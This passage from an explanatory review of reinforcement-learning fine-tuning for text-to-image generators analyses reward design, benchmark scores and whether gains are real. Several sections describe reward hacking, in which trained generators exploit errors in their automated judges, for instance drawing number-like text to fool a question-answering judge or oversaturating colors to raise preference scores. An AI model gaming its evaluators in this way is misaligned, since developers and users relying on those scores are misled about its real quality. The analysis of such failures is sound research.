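| Attribute binding | 18% | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| All six tasks | | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The trained model beat GPT-4o's score of 0.84. The largest gain was on position, which had the most training prompts. Attribute binding rose by 34 points but was the weakest skill after training.

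The same detector and color classifier supplied the training reward and the test score. Removing the test prompts from training rules out memorized prompts, but the test score still isn't independent of the reward. Suppose the second picture in the example shows three cats, but two of them overlap and the detector merges them into one. Training then treats a correct picture as a failure and pushes the generator toward cats that stand apart. The test also favors cats that stand apart, so the score rises even if the generator could already draw three cats.

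A jump from 0.24 to 0.99 is too large to dismiss as detector errors alone, given how well GenEval agreed with human annotators in 2023. But that agreement was measured on images from generators that hadn't been trained on the detector's scores, so a score of 0.95 doesn't establish that people would accept 95% of the images. Scores also rose on most parts of a benchmark with different prompts and judges, which suggests at least some of the improvement is real.

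Flow-GRPO can use other rewards in the same way. In a second task, the prompts asked for a sign with specific words on it. The reward was

r = max(1 − (edits needed to correct the text) / (characters requested), 0)

A sign that reads "COFEE" instead of "COFFEE" is one edit away from the six-character target, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Text accuracy measured this way rose from 59% to 92% on new prompts, and here too the test metric was the same as the training reward.

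Liu and colleagues also tried simpler updates with the same group size. One fine-tuned the generator on the best image of each group, another weighted all the images by their reward, and a third used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the best image more probable relative to the worst. Flow-GRPO reached higher rewards than any of them. This is evidence that it is a stronger optimizer, which is useful when the reward is accurate but riskier when it isn't.

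### Autoregressive generators and mixed rewards

Some generators produce a picture as a sequence of tokens, each representing a small patch, much as a language model writes text. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Reinforcement learning needs both the randomness and the probabilities, so it can train these generators without a special sampler.

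*T2I-R1* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained Janus-Pro, a generator of this kind. The model first writes a description of the scene and then produces the image tokens. GRPO generates several plans and pictures for each prompt and applies each picture's advantage to both the words of its plan and its image tokens. Given a prompt about the typical flower of the country where Amsterdam is located, the trained model identifies the flower as a tulip in its written plan.

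The reward is an average over several judges, including a model of human preferences, an object detector and a VQA model. Before training, GPT-4o mini lists the objects and attributes in each prompt so that the judges know what to check. The detector's part of the reward depends on the type of prompt:

| Prompt contains | Detector's reward |
|---|---|
| A spatial relation | 0.6 × position score + 0.4 × share of objects found |
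| A number | Share of objects present in the right number |
| Neither | Share of objects found |

The position score is 1 if the objects lie in the right direction and far enough apart, and 0 if the direction is wrong. If they are too close together, the score is how much their boxes overlap.

As the rules are written, a prompt with both a number and a spatial relation is scored by the spatial rule, which comes first and doesn't check the count. For "a brown dog left of two white cups", the detector would give full marks to a picture with three cups, as long as the dog was on the correct side. Another judge would have to detect the extra cup. The counting rule is stricter than Flow-GRPO's, because it gives no credit for two cats when the prompt asks for three.

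Jiang and colleagues wanted the mixture to cover more aspects of a picture and to prevent the generator from exploiting any single judge. A judge's influence depends on how much its scores vary within a group as well as on its share in the average, because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If the detector's rewards range from 0 to 1 while the preference scores range from 0.27 to 0.29, the detector has almost all the influence. Clark and colleagues had a related problem with their mixture of three scores, whose gradients differed greatly in size. They chose weights of 10, 2 and 0.05 after evaluating samples from a few settings.

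The trained model scored 13% higher than Janus-Pro on T2I-CompBench and 19% higher on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require background knowledge. T2I-CompBench is a better test than the training reward, but it also relies partly on a VQA model and a detector, which may make some of the same errors as the models that scored images during training. The written plan could also account for part of the gain, since describing a layout helps some generators even without training on a score.

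*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) separates the training target from the test more clearly. It compares GRPO and DPO using five rewards on T2I-CompBench, then tests on GenEval whether the results carry over outside the training domain.

### What developers disclose about production models

Research projects such as Flow-GRPO publish their reward rules because the rules are part of the method. Reports on general-purpose models vary more in what they disclose. According to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), developers first fine-tuned the model on realistic, detailed images chosen with the help of human annotators. They then used DPO for relatively large-scale training and GRPO for a smaller final refinement. In its outline of this training, the report describes the GRPO judge only as "a reward model", which could measure faithfulness, attractiveness or both.

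Reinforcement learning has since become a large enough part of the work to have its own report, the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026). It cites ImageReward, along with a method for combining several rewards and another for preventing overoptimization in flow models. These citations show that the developers knew of the techniques, but not which rewards they used.

The report on Seedream 2.0, ByteDance's 2025 image model, is more specific about at least one skill. It gives the formula for text accuracy that Liu and colleagues adopted.

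To interpret a production model's GenEval score, readers need to know whether the developers trained the model on GenEval's evaluator, on prompts made from its templates, or on a judge trained on its labels. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a score of 0.9 is an independent test result or the final value of the training reward.

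## How do trained generators exploit their judges?

A generator can raise a faithfulness reward without drawing better pictures, either by exploiting the judge's errors or by getting worse in ways the judge doesn't measure. For the prompt "a brown dog left of two white cups", a picture with one cup and a large "2" on the wall exploits an error if the judge counts two cups. A garish picture with the right dog and cups does match the prompt, so its only flaw is one the judge doesn't measure.

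Image qualities that the reward doesn't measure can get worse even when the reward contains no errors. In one test of DDPO, Black and colleagues rewarded Stable Diffusion for pictures that make large JPEG files. File size can be measured exactly, so there was no error to exploit. The model added fine noise and sharp edges, which JPEG compresses poorly. When the researchers rewarded small files instead, the model removed the backgrounds and smoothed what remained.

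### Question-answering judges and written text

Black and colleagues also trained the model on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, with the vision-language model LLaVA as the judge. The generator learned to draw text that loosely resembled the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. LLaVA responds to writing in a picture as well as to objects, so a shape like the word "six" can make it output "six" when the picture shows four animals. Typographic attacks exploit the same weakness in CLIP.

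The judge accepted pictures that were wrong, so this is a clear case of an exploited error. It also shows that a generator can learn to exploit such an error without the judge's gradient, as long as the original model occasionally draws something like letters. However, the evidence consists of sample pictures, and Black and colleagues left a systematic study of overoptimization to later work, so we don't know how often the exploit occurs.

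Their main faithfulness reward, which compared LLaVA's description of a picture with the prompt, had a different weakness. It used the recall version of BERTScore, a text-similarity measure, to measure how much of the prompt the description covered. Extra details in the description didn't lower the score, so a picture of a dolphin riding a bike past a crowd the prompt didn't mention could score as well as one of a dolphin riding alone.

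Rewards for written text leave other qualities of the image unmeasured. The text reward in Flow-GRPO counts the edits needed to correct the words, so a sign that reads "COFFEE" gets a full score whether it hangs over a shop door or fills half the picture. Larger letters are probably also easier for the text-reading software to read. In their survey, Wang and colleagues list unnaturally gigantic text overlays among the known results of such rewards. Since the words are correct, this is decay in an unmeasured quality, unless the letters also crowd out something else the prompt asked for.

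*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) trained a generator with a reward that adapts during training and compared it with Flow-GRPO. With text accuracy as the reward, the two methods had similar benchmark results, but the new method's pictures won 85.3% of the comparisons on aesthetics. Both models had been trained with a reward, so the result doesn't show how much aesthetic quality either lost relative to the original generator.

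*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that certain reward models favor pictures with unrequested, garbled writing, which encourages generators to add it. If the prompt doesn't mention text, a judge that checks only the requested items won't penalize the writing.

### Simple scenes for detectors

Hong and colleagues compared several kinds of judge under the same conditions. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a version of the generator with about one billion parameters, on the prompts from T2I-R1 for roughly 3,000 steps. They used three judges:

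- **HPS** is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which picture people prefer.
- **Grounding DINO** is a detector that looks for the objects named in a text.
- **ORM** is a multimodal language model fine-tuned to decide whether a picture matches its prompt.

A fourth run combined HPS and Grounding DINO. During training, the researchers tracked these three scores and five others, including an aesthetic score and DeQA, which estimates image quality.

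| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Grounding DINO, ORM |
| Grounding DINO | Grounding DINO | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA |
| ORM | ORM | HPS, aesthetic score, DeQA |

In the run trained on HPS alone, the scores began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. The combined reward produced steadier but smaller improvements. PickScore, VQAScore and a general-purpose judge called UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

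The sample pictures suggest an explanation for these numbers. Models trained on Grounding DINO or ORM drew simpler scenes, with the requested objects in the middle and less variety and realism. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the two judges, which check whether the objects are present and match the prompt. For "a photo of a cow", a lone cow on a plain background is a correct answer, and a detector can find it easily. The models therefore lost variety and realism, which the judges don't measure, without exploiting an error in the judging. The researchers didn't count how many pictures had become simpler, so this part of their account rests on selected examples.

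Tests with outside judges give more mixed results. WISE, the benchmark whose prompts require background knowledge, uses GPT-4o to grade how well an image fits its prompt (consistency) and how realistic it looks. Hong and colleagues ran it on Janus-Pro-1B and a larger version with seven billion parameters.

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
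| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |

Every reward raised the small model's grades for both prompt consistency and realism. With the large model, training on HPS lowered both grades, training on Grounding DINO made the pictures slightly more consistent with their prompts but less realistic, and training on ORM improved both grades a little. One explanation is that the small model had so many faults that even a crude reward helped, while the large model was already good enough that a crude reward could make it worse.

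A third benchmark, EvalAlign, measures whether the content of a picture is plausible. Its scores rose or fell by no more than about 3%, and at both model sizes they rose slightly after training on Grounding DINO. So the sample pictures, DeQA and one of the two WISE comparisons support the claim that detector rewards make pictures less realistic, while the other results contradict it. GPT-4o may also overlook defects that a person would notice, and Hong and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained models.

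### Why tied scores leave room for distorted objects

Hong and colleagues found malformed objects and bodies in the sample pictures under all four rewards, such as bent tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs, and a human body fused with a bear's head. To test whether judges penalize such defects, they used the 202 pairs of clean and defective pictures mentioned earlier, with both pictures in a pair generated from the same prompt. A judge earned one point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

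| Judge | Accuracy | Clean picture higher | Defective picture higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| DeQA | 0.51 | 104 | 98 | 0 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |
| MANIQA | 0.39 | 80 | 122 | 0 |

Guessing would give 0.50. The first three judges score almost the same, but for different reasons. HPS always scored one picture above the other, but its choices were hardly better than chance. Grounding DINO usually gave both pictures the same score. In the 59 pairs where its scores differed, it rated the clean picture higher 78% of the time. MANIQA, which is supposed to measure image quality, rated the defective picture higher in 60% of pairs, too many to put down to chance.

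One example compares a clean and a distorted picture of a bird above a pair of scissors. For matching the prompt, Grounding DINO gave both pictures 1.0, its full score, while ORM gave both 0. Neither judge distinguished between them, and HPS scored the distorted picture higher, at 0.299 compared with 0.280 for the clean one.

A simplified model of reinforcement learning shows what a tie does. Suppose each update changes a picture's probability in proportion to how far its reward r is from the average:

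p_new = p × (1 + η (r − average reward))

Here η is a small constant. If a share q of the pictures for a prompt have a defect, one update changes that share by

Δq = η × q × (1 − q) × (r_defective − r_clean)

where the last two terms are the average rewards of defective and clean pictures. Suppose 20% of the tennis rackets are bent. If the judge gives bent and straight rackets the same reward on average, the last factor is zero, and the share stays at 20% however long training lasts. If bent rackets average 0.95 and straight ones 0.90, perhaps because the bent ones happen to be larger and easier to detect, bent rackets become more common with every update.

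In a real generator, all pictures come from the same weights, so an update that makes scenes simpler can also change how the model draws hands or rackets. If the new hands are worse but the judge gives them the same score, no later update corrects them. Equal scores therefore let distortions persist without rewarding them. On the 202 pairs, when Grounding DINO's scores differed, they tended to favor the clean picture.

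The training runs offer less evidence that optimization caused these defects. Hong and colleagues built a separate judge, ArtifactReward, to recognize them, and its score showed no meaningful increase during training with the existing rewards. Training therefore didn't clean up the pictures, but the result doesn't show that it added defects. If a defective picture still shows everything in the prompt, a high faithfulness score is correct, so most of these cases belong with the unmeasured losses. A head fused with another animal's body is harder to classify, because a person might not accept it as either of the two objects requested.

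### Preference scores and saturated colors

Developers often add a preference score to a faithfulness reward to keep the pictures attractive, but that score has errors of its own. When Hong and colleagues trained a model on HPS, a preference score, it produced vivid backgrounds and striking colors, and many pictures became oversaturated and unrealistic. Adding Grounding DINO to the reward didn't solve the problem.

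To test whether color alone can raise such scores, *Guidance Matters* (2026) varied only the color saturation of 20 real photographs from COCO. HPS scores rose significantly with saturation for 14 of the 20, and ImageReward scores did so for the same number. Every version of a photograph showed the same objects in the same arrangement, so the higher scores did not reflect greater faithfulness to the prompt.

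People tend to like colorful pictures, so more color may be a real improvement up to a point. If a preference judge's score keeps rising after people would prefer a less garish picture, the generator is exploiting an error in the judge. A faithfulness judge can still score that picture correctly, because a garish picture can show everything in the prompt, but its score doesn't measure the loss in appeal.

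Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, saw a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo on CLIP similarity alone, using the judge's gradients. After 400 steps, the model's CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and its score on ICT, another judge of how well an image fits its text, by 6.2%. Its scores on two preference models, HPS and HP, had fallen by 2.8% and 4.4%. The higher ICT score suggests that some of the gain in faithfulness was real, but the lower preference scores suggest that the images became less attractive.

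Training on HPS had the opposite effect. The trained model scored higher than the original on HPS for 88% of the test prompts, but higher on CLIP similarity for only 37%.

Human raters seem to have noticed little improvement from HPS training. Ten people compared pictures from Ba and colleagues' method with those from several other models, judging both faithfulness to the prompt and attractiveness. They preferred the new method to the untrained generator in 76% of comparisons, to the HPS-trained model in 74%, and to the HP-trained model in 61%. If HPS training had made the pictures much better, its figure should also have been clearly below 76%. This evidence is indirect because the raters didn't compare the HPS-trained model with the untrained generator.

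Ba and colleagues propose two causes of this hacking. First, they argue that judges are easier to exploit when they predict human choices poorly. On two collections of human preferences, CLIP predicted people's choices 60% of the time, HPS 73%, ICT 88% and HP 88%. In the human comparisons, raters thought more highly of the HP-trained model than of the HPS-trained one, which fits this idea. However, an earlier paper by the same lead author introduced both ICT and one of the two collections, so the ranking may favor the team's own judges.

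Their second argument starts from differences in how high a score each prompt allows. A sunset over the sea can probably earn a higher preference score than a gray stone on a gray floor. If training pushes all pictures toward the same high target, the only way for the stone picture to reach it may be to add colors that don't belong. But the usual loss is a constant target minus the reward, and the constant doesn't affect the gradient, so lowering the target would change nothing. The problem is instead that the gradient keeps pushing after a picture is as good as its prompt allows.

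Preference rewards can also change a picture's style against the user's wishes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a tendency toward photorealism even when the prompt asks for a cartoon. Black and colleagues saw the opposite shift, from realistic animals to cartoons, but their prompts didn't specify a style. Of these two shifts, only the first contradicts the prompt, so it counts as an exploited error if the judge rewards it. The shift can be hard to recognize in a single picture, so the researchers also compare the picture with the original model's output for the same prompt.

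### Higher scores from stronger guidance

A developer can raise many of these scores without any training by strengthening classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's influence on each denoising step. *Guidance Matters* raised the guidance scale from 5.5 to 20 for SDXL. CLIPScore, HPS and ImageReward rose, while PickScore and the aesthetic score didn't follow the same pattern. For "An astronaut riding a horse", the same change raised HPS from 31.5 to 32.6 but made the picture visibly worse.

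GenEval scores also rose, but less steadily. SDXL scored 55.8% at a guidance scale of 5.5, 57.5% at 7.4 and 59.6% at 14.1, then fell to 56.5% at 16.1. Differences of a point or two may be due to chance, but all eight higher settings beat 5.5. Part of this gain is probably real, because stronger guidance makes a picture follow its prompt more closely. If so, GenEval's scores are accurate for the objects but don't measure the damage to the colors. HPS is meant to predict overall preference, though, so a higher HPS score for a spoiled picture is a mistake.

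This matters for any claim that a new method improves generation, because the method may just be a roundabout way of increasing guidance. To check for this, *Guidance Matters* calculates an effective guidance scale. If ε is the method's noise prediction at one step, ε_prompt the model's prediction with the prompt and ε_empty its prediction without it, then

effective scale = (ε − ε_empty) · (ε_prompt − ε_empty) / |ε_prompt − ε_empty|²

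The formula measures how far the method moves the prediction in the direction that ordinary guidance moves it. The researchers average this over all steps and run ordinary guidance at the resulting scale. The table shows how often a method's pictures scored higher on HPS than those of ordinary guidance across 3,200 prompts.

| Method | Effective scale | Wins against a scale of 5.5 | Wins at the matched scale |
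|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 12.4 | 91% | 72% |
| CFG++ | 9.1 | 83% | 66% |
| Self-attention guidance | 7.4 | 80% | 64% |
| Transcendent diffusion guidance | 8.3 | 67% | 47% |
| Adaptive projected guidance | 13.3 | 18% | 19% |

The researchers designed transcendent diffusion guidance as a demonstration. It deletes half of the prompt's words at random to get a weaker prediction, then steers away from that prediction. It won two-thirds of the ordinary comparisons, enough to look like an advance, but its lead disappeared once the guidance scales matched. Adaptive projected guidance, the only method in the table designed to prevent oversaturation, scored lower on HPS than ordinary guidance more than 80% of the time, so a developer who relied on HPS would have rejected it.

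These win rates come from automatic scores, and the claim that strong guidance spoils the pictures rests mainly on examples. FID, which measures distance from real photographs (lower is better), gives the claim some numerical support. On COCO captions, it rose from 13.6 at a guidance scale of 5.5 to 14.2 and 16.1 in two runs with stronger guidance.

Reinforcement learning could produce a similar effect by changing the weights so that the prompt has more influence on each step. Comparing the trained and original models at the same guidance scale can't rule this out, so researchers would also have to test the original model at higher scales.

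### Loss of variety within a prompt

Judges normally score one picture at a time, so they can't tell whether ten pictures for the same prompt are all alike. Pure reward maximization even favors this. If picture i has probability p_i and reward r_i, then

average reward = Σ_i p_i r_i ≤ highest reward

and the two sides are equal only if the generator never draws anything but top-scoring pictures. If a single picture has the highest score, the ideal solution is to draw that picture every time. Wang and colleagues cite theoretical work that makes this point about image generators, and they conclude that loss of variety is built into the objective.

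Training can amplify differences in reward that aren't meaningful. Suppose half of a generator's pictures of "a brown dog" show it sitting, with a preference score of 0.29, and half show it standing, with 0.30. GRPO magnifies small differences within a group, so the standing dogs get an advantage of 1 and the sitting dogs −1. Training then pushes the generator strongly away from sitting dogs, although either pose fits the prompt. Each picture may still be correct, but a user who asks for four versions gets four standing dogs.

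Loss of diversity has been measured less often than falling quality scores. Hong and colleagues report, from sample pictures, that the models trained on Grounding DINO and ORM produce less diverse images. *Guidance Matters* reports figures for stronger guidance on OneIG-Bench, a benchmark that scores prompt match and diversity separately.

| Guidance scale | Prompt match | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
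| 5.5 | 0.564 | 0.440 |
| 7.5 | 0.584 | 0.423 |
| 10 | 0.594 | 0.404 |

Over this range, prompt match improved by 5% and diversity fell by 8%. Following the prompt naturally reduces some variety, since a generator that always draws the requested brown dog no longer draws black ones. The diversity score alone can't separate that from a loss of poses, breeds and backgrounds that the prompt left open.

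## How much of the gain in compositional skill is real?

Flow-GRPO raised SD3.5-M's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, but the detector used to compute that score also supplied the training reward. The gain has at least three possible explanations. The model may have learned to compose scenes that it couldn't draw before. It may now succeed on most attempts at scenes that it used to get right on only a few. Or its images may score higher with the detector without being more accurate.

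If the model learned composition, the skill should carry over to new objects and to prompts that the original model never got right. If it only became more consistent, choosing the best of several images from the original model should work as well as training. If it adapted to the detector, the gain should shrink when people or different models judge the images. All three explanations may be partly true, and their shares may differ between skills.

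### New objects and larger numbers

Liu and colleagues ran three tests of whether Flow-GRPO's gains carry over. In one, they trained a model on prompts covering 60 of the detector's 80 object classes and tested it on the other 20.

| GenEval task, unseen classes | SD3.5-M | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Colors | 0.87 | 0.97 |
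| Position | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| Attribute binding | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| All six tasks | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on practice with particular objects. The largest gap from the main model was on the position task, where the score was 0.84 compared with the main model's 0.99.

Another test used prompts for five or six objects, whereas the training prompts had specified two, three or four. Accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48, so the model had learned more than fixed arrangements for the numbers of objects it was trained on, although it still failed more than half the time.

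Both tests relied on GenEval's detector, so they provide little evidence about the third explanation. Learning to space objects out to suit the detector would also raise scores on unseen objects and larger groups.

For the remaining test, Liu and colleagues ran T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench, on the model that had scored 0.95 on GenEval.

| T2I-CompBench++ category | SD3.5-M | After Flow-GRPO |
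|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 |
| Position in the plane | 0.285 | 0.545 |
| Position in depth | 0.374 | 0.447 |
| Number | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Non-spatial relations | 0.315 | 0.320 |

The score for position in the plane nearly doubled. GenEval's templates mention neither texture nor shape, and the texture score fell slightly while the shape score rose. The improvement in color is useful evidence because a VQA model computes that score. The position score improved much more, but another object detector computes it, and that detector may make some of the same mistakes as GenEval's.

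### Sharpening and unlocking

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, asked how much of the gain was already present in the original model's images. For each of GenEval's 553 prompts, they generated 32 images with SD3.5-M and 32 with the public Flow-GRPO checkpoint, using the same 32 starting noises for both.

They counted an image as correct only if it contained exactly the requested number of each object. GenEval's official rule ignores extra objects except on counting prompts. The success rate rose from 0.51 to 0.91 under the strict rule, and from 0.64 to 0.94 on the same images under the official rule. The scores under the two rules differ because of images with extra objects, which made up 13% of the original model's images and less than 3% of the trained model's.

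To find out what several attempts would achieve, Zhang and Liu estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k images is correct. If m of n images for a prompt are correct, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from n. With two correct images among 32, for example, pass@8 is 44%.

They then looked for the smallest number of images from the original model whose pass@k matches the trained model's success rate with one image. They call a gain "sharpening" if 32 or fewer are enough and pass@32 rises by no more than 0.02. They call it "unlocking" if even 32 are not enough, and "mixed" in all other cases.

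| GenEval task | pass@1, before → after | pass@32, before → after | Original images worth one trained image | Type of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 → 0.98 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 4 | Sharpening |
| Two objects | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 10 | Sharpening |
| Counting | 0.55 → 0.94 | 0.99 → 1.00 | 8 | Sharpening |
| Colors | 0.71 → 0.89 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 5 | Sharpening |
| Position | 0.16 → 0.94 | 0.69 → 1.00 | More than 32 | Unlocking |
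| Attribute binding | 0.37 → 0.79 | 0.90 → 0.98 | 8 | Mixed |
| All prompts | 0.51 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.99 | 31 | |

For five of the skills, it takes 4 to 10 images to match the trained model's single image. For position, Zhang and Liu went up to 128 images and still reached only 0.89, below the trained model's 0.94 with one. The overall figure of 31 images therefore doesn't fit any individual skill.

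In the four sharpened skills, the original model had already solved 347 of the 353 prompts at least once in 32 attempts. Only six prompts were left to unlock, so the result doesn't show that training can't unlock these skills. The label for attribute binding also depends on the scoring rule. It counts as sharpening under the official rule, because for several prompts that the original model seemed unable to solve, its images had failed only because they contained extra objects.

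The original model failed all 32 attempts at each of 31 position prompts, including ordinary ones such as "a cup left of an umbrella". The trained model solved all 31, with an average success rate of 93%. With 128 attempts per prompt, the original model solved 20 of the 31 at least once, so "unlocking" a prompt can mean that a very rare success became routine.

The trained model's success rate on position prompts hardly depended on how often the original model had succeeded, whereas the dependence was strong for the other skills.

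| Original model's successes in 32 attempts | Trained model, position | Trained model, other five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 1–2 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 3–8 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 9–16 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

Zhang and Liu consider this their most important evidence. If training had only made existing successes more frequent, prompts with no successes before training should have ended up well behind the others on position too.

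They also calculated how much of the gain a developer could get by selecting among the original model's images. For each prompt, they used the original model's pass@k as the success rate with selection, but capped it at the trained model's success rate so that a surplus on easy prompts couldn't offset a shortfall on hard ones.

| Prompts | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 26% | 41% | 63% |
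| Other five tasks | 76% | 90% | 97% |
| All | 59% | 73% | 85% |

Position accounted for 35% of the total gain. Most of the other 65% could be achieved without training, by generating eight images and selecting the best with the same detector. Both methods rely on that detector, so comparing them doesn't show whether its scores were accurate.

Training a Flow-GRPO checkpoint to render text made it more reliable and also extended what it could render. On 200 new prompts, the share of images with exactly the right text rose from 19% to 64%. The original model can get the text right on 64% of prompts if it has 12 attempts at each. But the share of prompts with at least one correct image in 32 attempts (pass@32) also rose, from 79% to 97%, and the trained model rendered 37 of the 42 strings that the original had failed on all 32 times. Long strings gained the most on pass@32, probably because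 they had the most room to improve.

### Why success on one prompt can help another

It seems odd that reinforcement learning could teach the model to solve prompts for which none of its images are correct. GRPO compares images made from the same prompt, so it can only reinforce differences that appear among those images. Flow-GRPO also fixes the amount of random noise in advance, so the model can't learn to generate more varied images when all its attempts fail.

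On a position prompt, a picture with one of each object in the wrong arrangement gets a partial reward of 0.75, and a picture with one object missing gets about 0.33. A group that contains both kinds of failure therefore teaches the model to draw both objects, but not where to put them.

Zhang and Liu's explanation is that the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Suppose an update raises the expected reward J_A on prompt A by a small step of size η. Its effect on the probability of a picture for prompt B is roughly

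change in log p(picture for B) = η × ∇ log p(picture for B) · ∇J_A

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. If they point in similar directions, learning to solve A also makes correct pictures for B more probable, even if the model has never drawn one. This should happen when both prompts fail for the same reason.

The original model often appears to fail position prompts because it tends to produce certain layouts. For "a dog right of a tie", it usually drew a dog wearing a tie, and for "a book above a laptop", it drew a book lying on the laptop. On the 31 unsolved prompts, it drew both objects in 28% of 128 attempts but arranged them correctly in only 5% of those pictures. When the trained model drew both objects, it arranged them correctly 98% of the time.

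The original model succeeded on other position prompts, which gave training something to reinforce. Position also had the largest share of the training prompts and the most prompts left to solve. Because these conditions were all present together, we can't tell from the public checkpoint which mattered most. Zhang and Liu didn't measure the gradients either, so the evidence for their explanation is indirect.

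An experiment in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) supports the idea that layout is central. On 33 prompts with large gains, 89% of the gain remained when the trained model made the first 8 of 40 denoising steps and the original model made the rest. In the reverse order, only 30% remained. A picture's rough arrangement takes shape in the early steps, so an improvement in layout should arise there.

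### The purple bear

Other failures depend on how the model interprets a particular phrase. Given the prompt "a purple bear", SD3.5-M draws a purple toy. The detector classifies it as a teddy bear, which is a separate class in COCO, so all 128 images from the original model and all 32 from the trained model failed. When Zhang and Liu checked the images against the teddy bear class instead, every one passed. A person might well accept the toy, in which case the original failure was a scoring error.

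On their account, practice with other prompts can't help, because those prompts don't have the same problem. The KL penalty also helps preserve the interpretation. They tested this with a checkpoint that Liu and colleagues had trained without the penalty. This checkpoint drew an animal instead of a toy in all 32 pictures. For "a brown orange", which the other two models always colored orange, it drew a dried slice and passed 31 times out of 32.

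Overall, the two trained models scored almost the same under the strict rule, 0.92 without the penalty and 0.91 with it. But the model without the penalty gave every picture the same pale background and produced nearly identical compositions from different starting noises. On ten prompts its success rate fell more than 10 points below the original model's, compared with one prompt for the model with the penalty. For "a white sandwich", the original model succeeded 9 times in 32, the model with the penalty 27 times, and the model without it once.

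Different judges also gave lower ratings to a model trained without the penalty. On new prompts, Bhatnagar found such a model less accurate than the one trained with the penalty, and no better than the best of 16 images from the original model.

Even with the penalty, the trained model's pictures lost variety, though it could satisfy many more requests than before. Zhang and Liu compared eight images per prompt using features from the image network DINOv2, and found that the average distance between images fell from 0.36 to 0.24. It also fell, from 0.34 to 0.24, when they compared only correct images. They needed this second comparison because wrong pictures tend to vary more than correct ones, so part of the overall drop could have come from having fewer mistakes. For position prompts, the trained model typically put the two objects apart on a plain background and repeated that layout across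 attempts.

### How the gain develops during training

To see whether sharpening or unlocking comes first, Zhang and Liu trained their own models on 60 object classes and held out the other 20. They used one GPU and far fewer images than the original Flow-GRPO run.

After 14,000 training images covering all the skills, the success rate on official prompts absent from training rose from 0.51 to 0.56. In every skill, two attempts per prompt were enough for the original model to match the trained model's success rate with one, and pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 images is correct, barely changed. The early gain therefore came almost entirely from sharpening, meaning that the model produced more often the correct images it could already produce.

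A second run used only position prompts. The table compares prompts whose two objects both appeared in training with prompts whose objects were both held out. "Unsolved" prompts are those the original model never got right in 32 attempts.

| Training images | pass@1, practiced objects | pass@1, held-out objects | Success on unsolved prompts, practiced | Success on unsolved prompts, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
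| 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| 26,000 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 44,000 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 64,000 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 78,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| 95,000 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.13 |

At first, both groups improved equally, with little progress on the unsolved prompts. Progress on those prompts came later and was much stronger for practiced objects. Practice on the exact prompt made no measurable difference. After 78,000 images, the success rate was 0.53 both on prompts from the training set and on new combinations of practiced objects.

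The model seems to have learned "left of" through practice with particular objects and then slowly extended it to others. A general rule should have worked equally well with every object the model could draw. However, there was only one run, with 13 and 17 unsolved prompts in the two groups, and progress stalled after 78,000 images for unknown reasons. The skill may spread much further with more training. Liu and colleagues' score of 0.84 for position with unseen objects suggests that it does, although they used GenEval's official scoring rule.

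### Harder prompts and a different judge

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) tests the public Flow-GRPO checkpoint on GenEval 2, which has longer prompts and uses a VQA model as its judge instead of the detector used in training. The paper generates 128 images per prompt and calculates the average score when the same judge picks the best of N.

| Images to choose from | SD3.5-M | Flow-GRPO checkpoint |
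|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 |
| 8 | 0.419 | 0.441 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 |

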